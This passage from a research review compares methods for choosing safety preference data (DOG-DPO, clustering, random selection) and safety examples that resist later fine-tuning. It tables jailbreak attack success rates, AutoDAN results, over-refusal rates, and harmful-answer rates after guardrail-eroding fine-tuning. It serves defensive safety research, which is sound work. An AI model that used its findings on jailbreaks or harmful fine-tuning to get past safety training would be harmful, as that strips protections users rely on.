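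Zhang, Nian and colleagues selected 30,000 of 259,000 pairs (11.6%) and trained two small models with DPO. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over four jailbreak benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 38.5% |
| 30,000 random | 18.9% | 30.8% |
| 30,000 by clustering | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| 30,000 by DOG-DPO without its diversity term | 3.9% | 23.1% |
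| 30,000 by DOG-DPO | 3.4% | 22.8% |
| All 259,000 | 2.3% | 25.6% |

On Llama, DOG-DPO achieved 95% of the reduction in attack success rate that came from training on all the pairs, but only about two-thirds of the improvement on the study's other measure, which combines tests of truthfulness and toxic language. Over-refusal rose from 12.8% before training to 15.7%, about the same as with random selection (16.0%). The configuration lists a single random seed, so small differences may be noise.

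The diversity term helped more when the budget was smaller. With 10,000 pairs, it lowered the attack success rate from 9.2% to 4.4% on Llama and from 27.3% to 23.5% on Gemma. Random selection was already effective on Llama 3.1 8B, which Zhang, Nian and colleagues trained with LoRA. The AutoDAN attack's success rate fell from 81.7% to 6.5% with 30,000 random pairs, and to 0.2% with DOG-DPO.

DOG-DPO reduced training time but did not save annotation, because all 259,000 pairs already had labels. A version for unlabelled pairs might be possible, since squaring the projections removes the sign, which depends on which response was preferred. But the method also subtracts each dataset's average difference before finding its main directions, and that average depends on the annotators' choices. Squaring each projection separately also loses information about how pairs differ from each other. For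 example, the perpendicular differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) both become (1, 1), so the method can treat complementary pairs as duplicates.

### Refusals that survive later fine-tuning

A developer may also want the model to keep refusing harmful requests after someone else fine-tunes it. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) tested whether this depends on how closely the safety data resembles the later training data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, mixing in safety examples from a pool of 7,774 harmful prompts with answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. They selected the safety examples by how similar their hidden states were to those of the later data. The table shows the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca or on the SAMSum dialogues.

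| Safety examples | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000 most similar | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 random | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 least similar | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 5,000 most similar | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000 random | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| All 7,774 | 32.3% | 29.7% |

Safety training on the least similar examples lasted best at each size, but with 5,000 examples it beat training on random ones by less than 2 points. Using the whole pool helped more. The study's headline difference of 10.33 points is between the least and most similar examples, not the least similar and random ones. It also comes from a test in which Hsiung and colleagues added more safety examples to Alpaca during fine-tuning.

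The advantage of the least similar safety examples disappeared when the fine-tuning data was instead 100 openly harmful examples. With 5,000 safety examples, the harmful share was 69.7% for the least similar and 67.0% for the most similar. This may help explain a conflicting result in *Pharmacist* (2025), which trains a selector to rank safety data for protection against harmful fine-tuning. Its selections gave harmfulness scores 3.54% lower than random selection and 15.14% lower than TaskVary, so TaskVary did worse than random. *DataRx* (2026), another study of safety data selection, describes TaskVary as choosing the safety examples least similar to the user's data, the same rule that did best in the Alpaca and SAMSum tests.

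The variety of the later data seems to matter too. In the anonymous review version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples from a single cluster of Alpaca gave a harmfulness score of 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for the 100 examples most similar to harmful data. But the cluster consisted of requests for lists, and He and colleagues had already found that lists are risky, so the result may reflect format as much as lack of variety.

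Hsiung and colleagues' rule requires knowing what the later training data will look like. It also uses the hidden state at the end of each answer, so a developer who wants annotators to write refusals would have to apply it to draft answers or to the prompts alone.

### Gradients and embeddings at a fixed labelling budget

No known study compares gradient diversity with embedding diversity on safety feedback at a fixed labelling budget. Comparisons of BADGE and Coreset used equal numbers of labels, but in ordinary classification. The ActiveDPO paper includes a comparison with APO, which uses features from a separate reward model, but APO kept its original responses while ActiveDPO generated new ones each round.

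The DOG-DPO experiments don't fill this gap either. The paper calls one of its baselines, Laser, a gradient method, but its running-time discussion states that Laser needs only one forward pass per candidate, which cannot produce a gradient. *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (2024) uses embeddings to choose widely separated inputs to label for a small evaluator, but doesn't compare this method with gradient-based selection on safety data.

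A direct test would apply the same diversity rule to gradients, hidden states and text embeddings from one pool of unlabelled safety pairs, with a random selection from that pool as a control. Annotators would label 1,000 pairs from each selection without knowing which method chose them. The developer would train the same model on each set with several random seeds and measure ASR and over-refusal. At $1.30 a label, the annotation would cost at most $5,200, and less if the selections overlapped.
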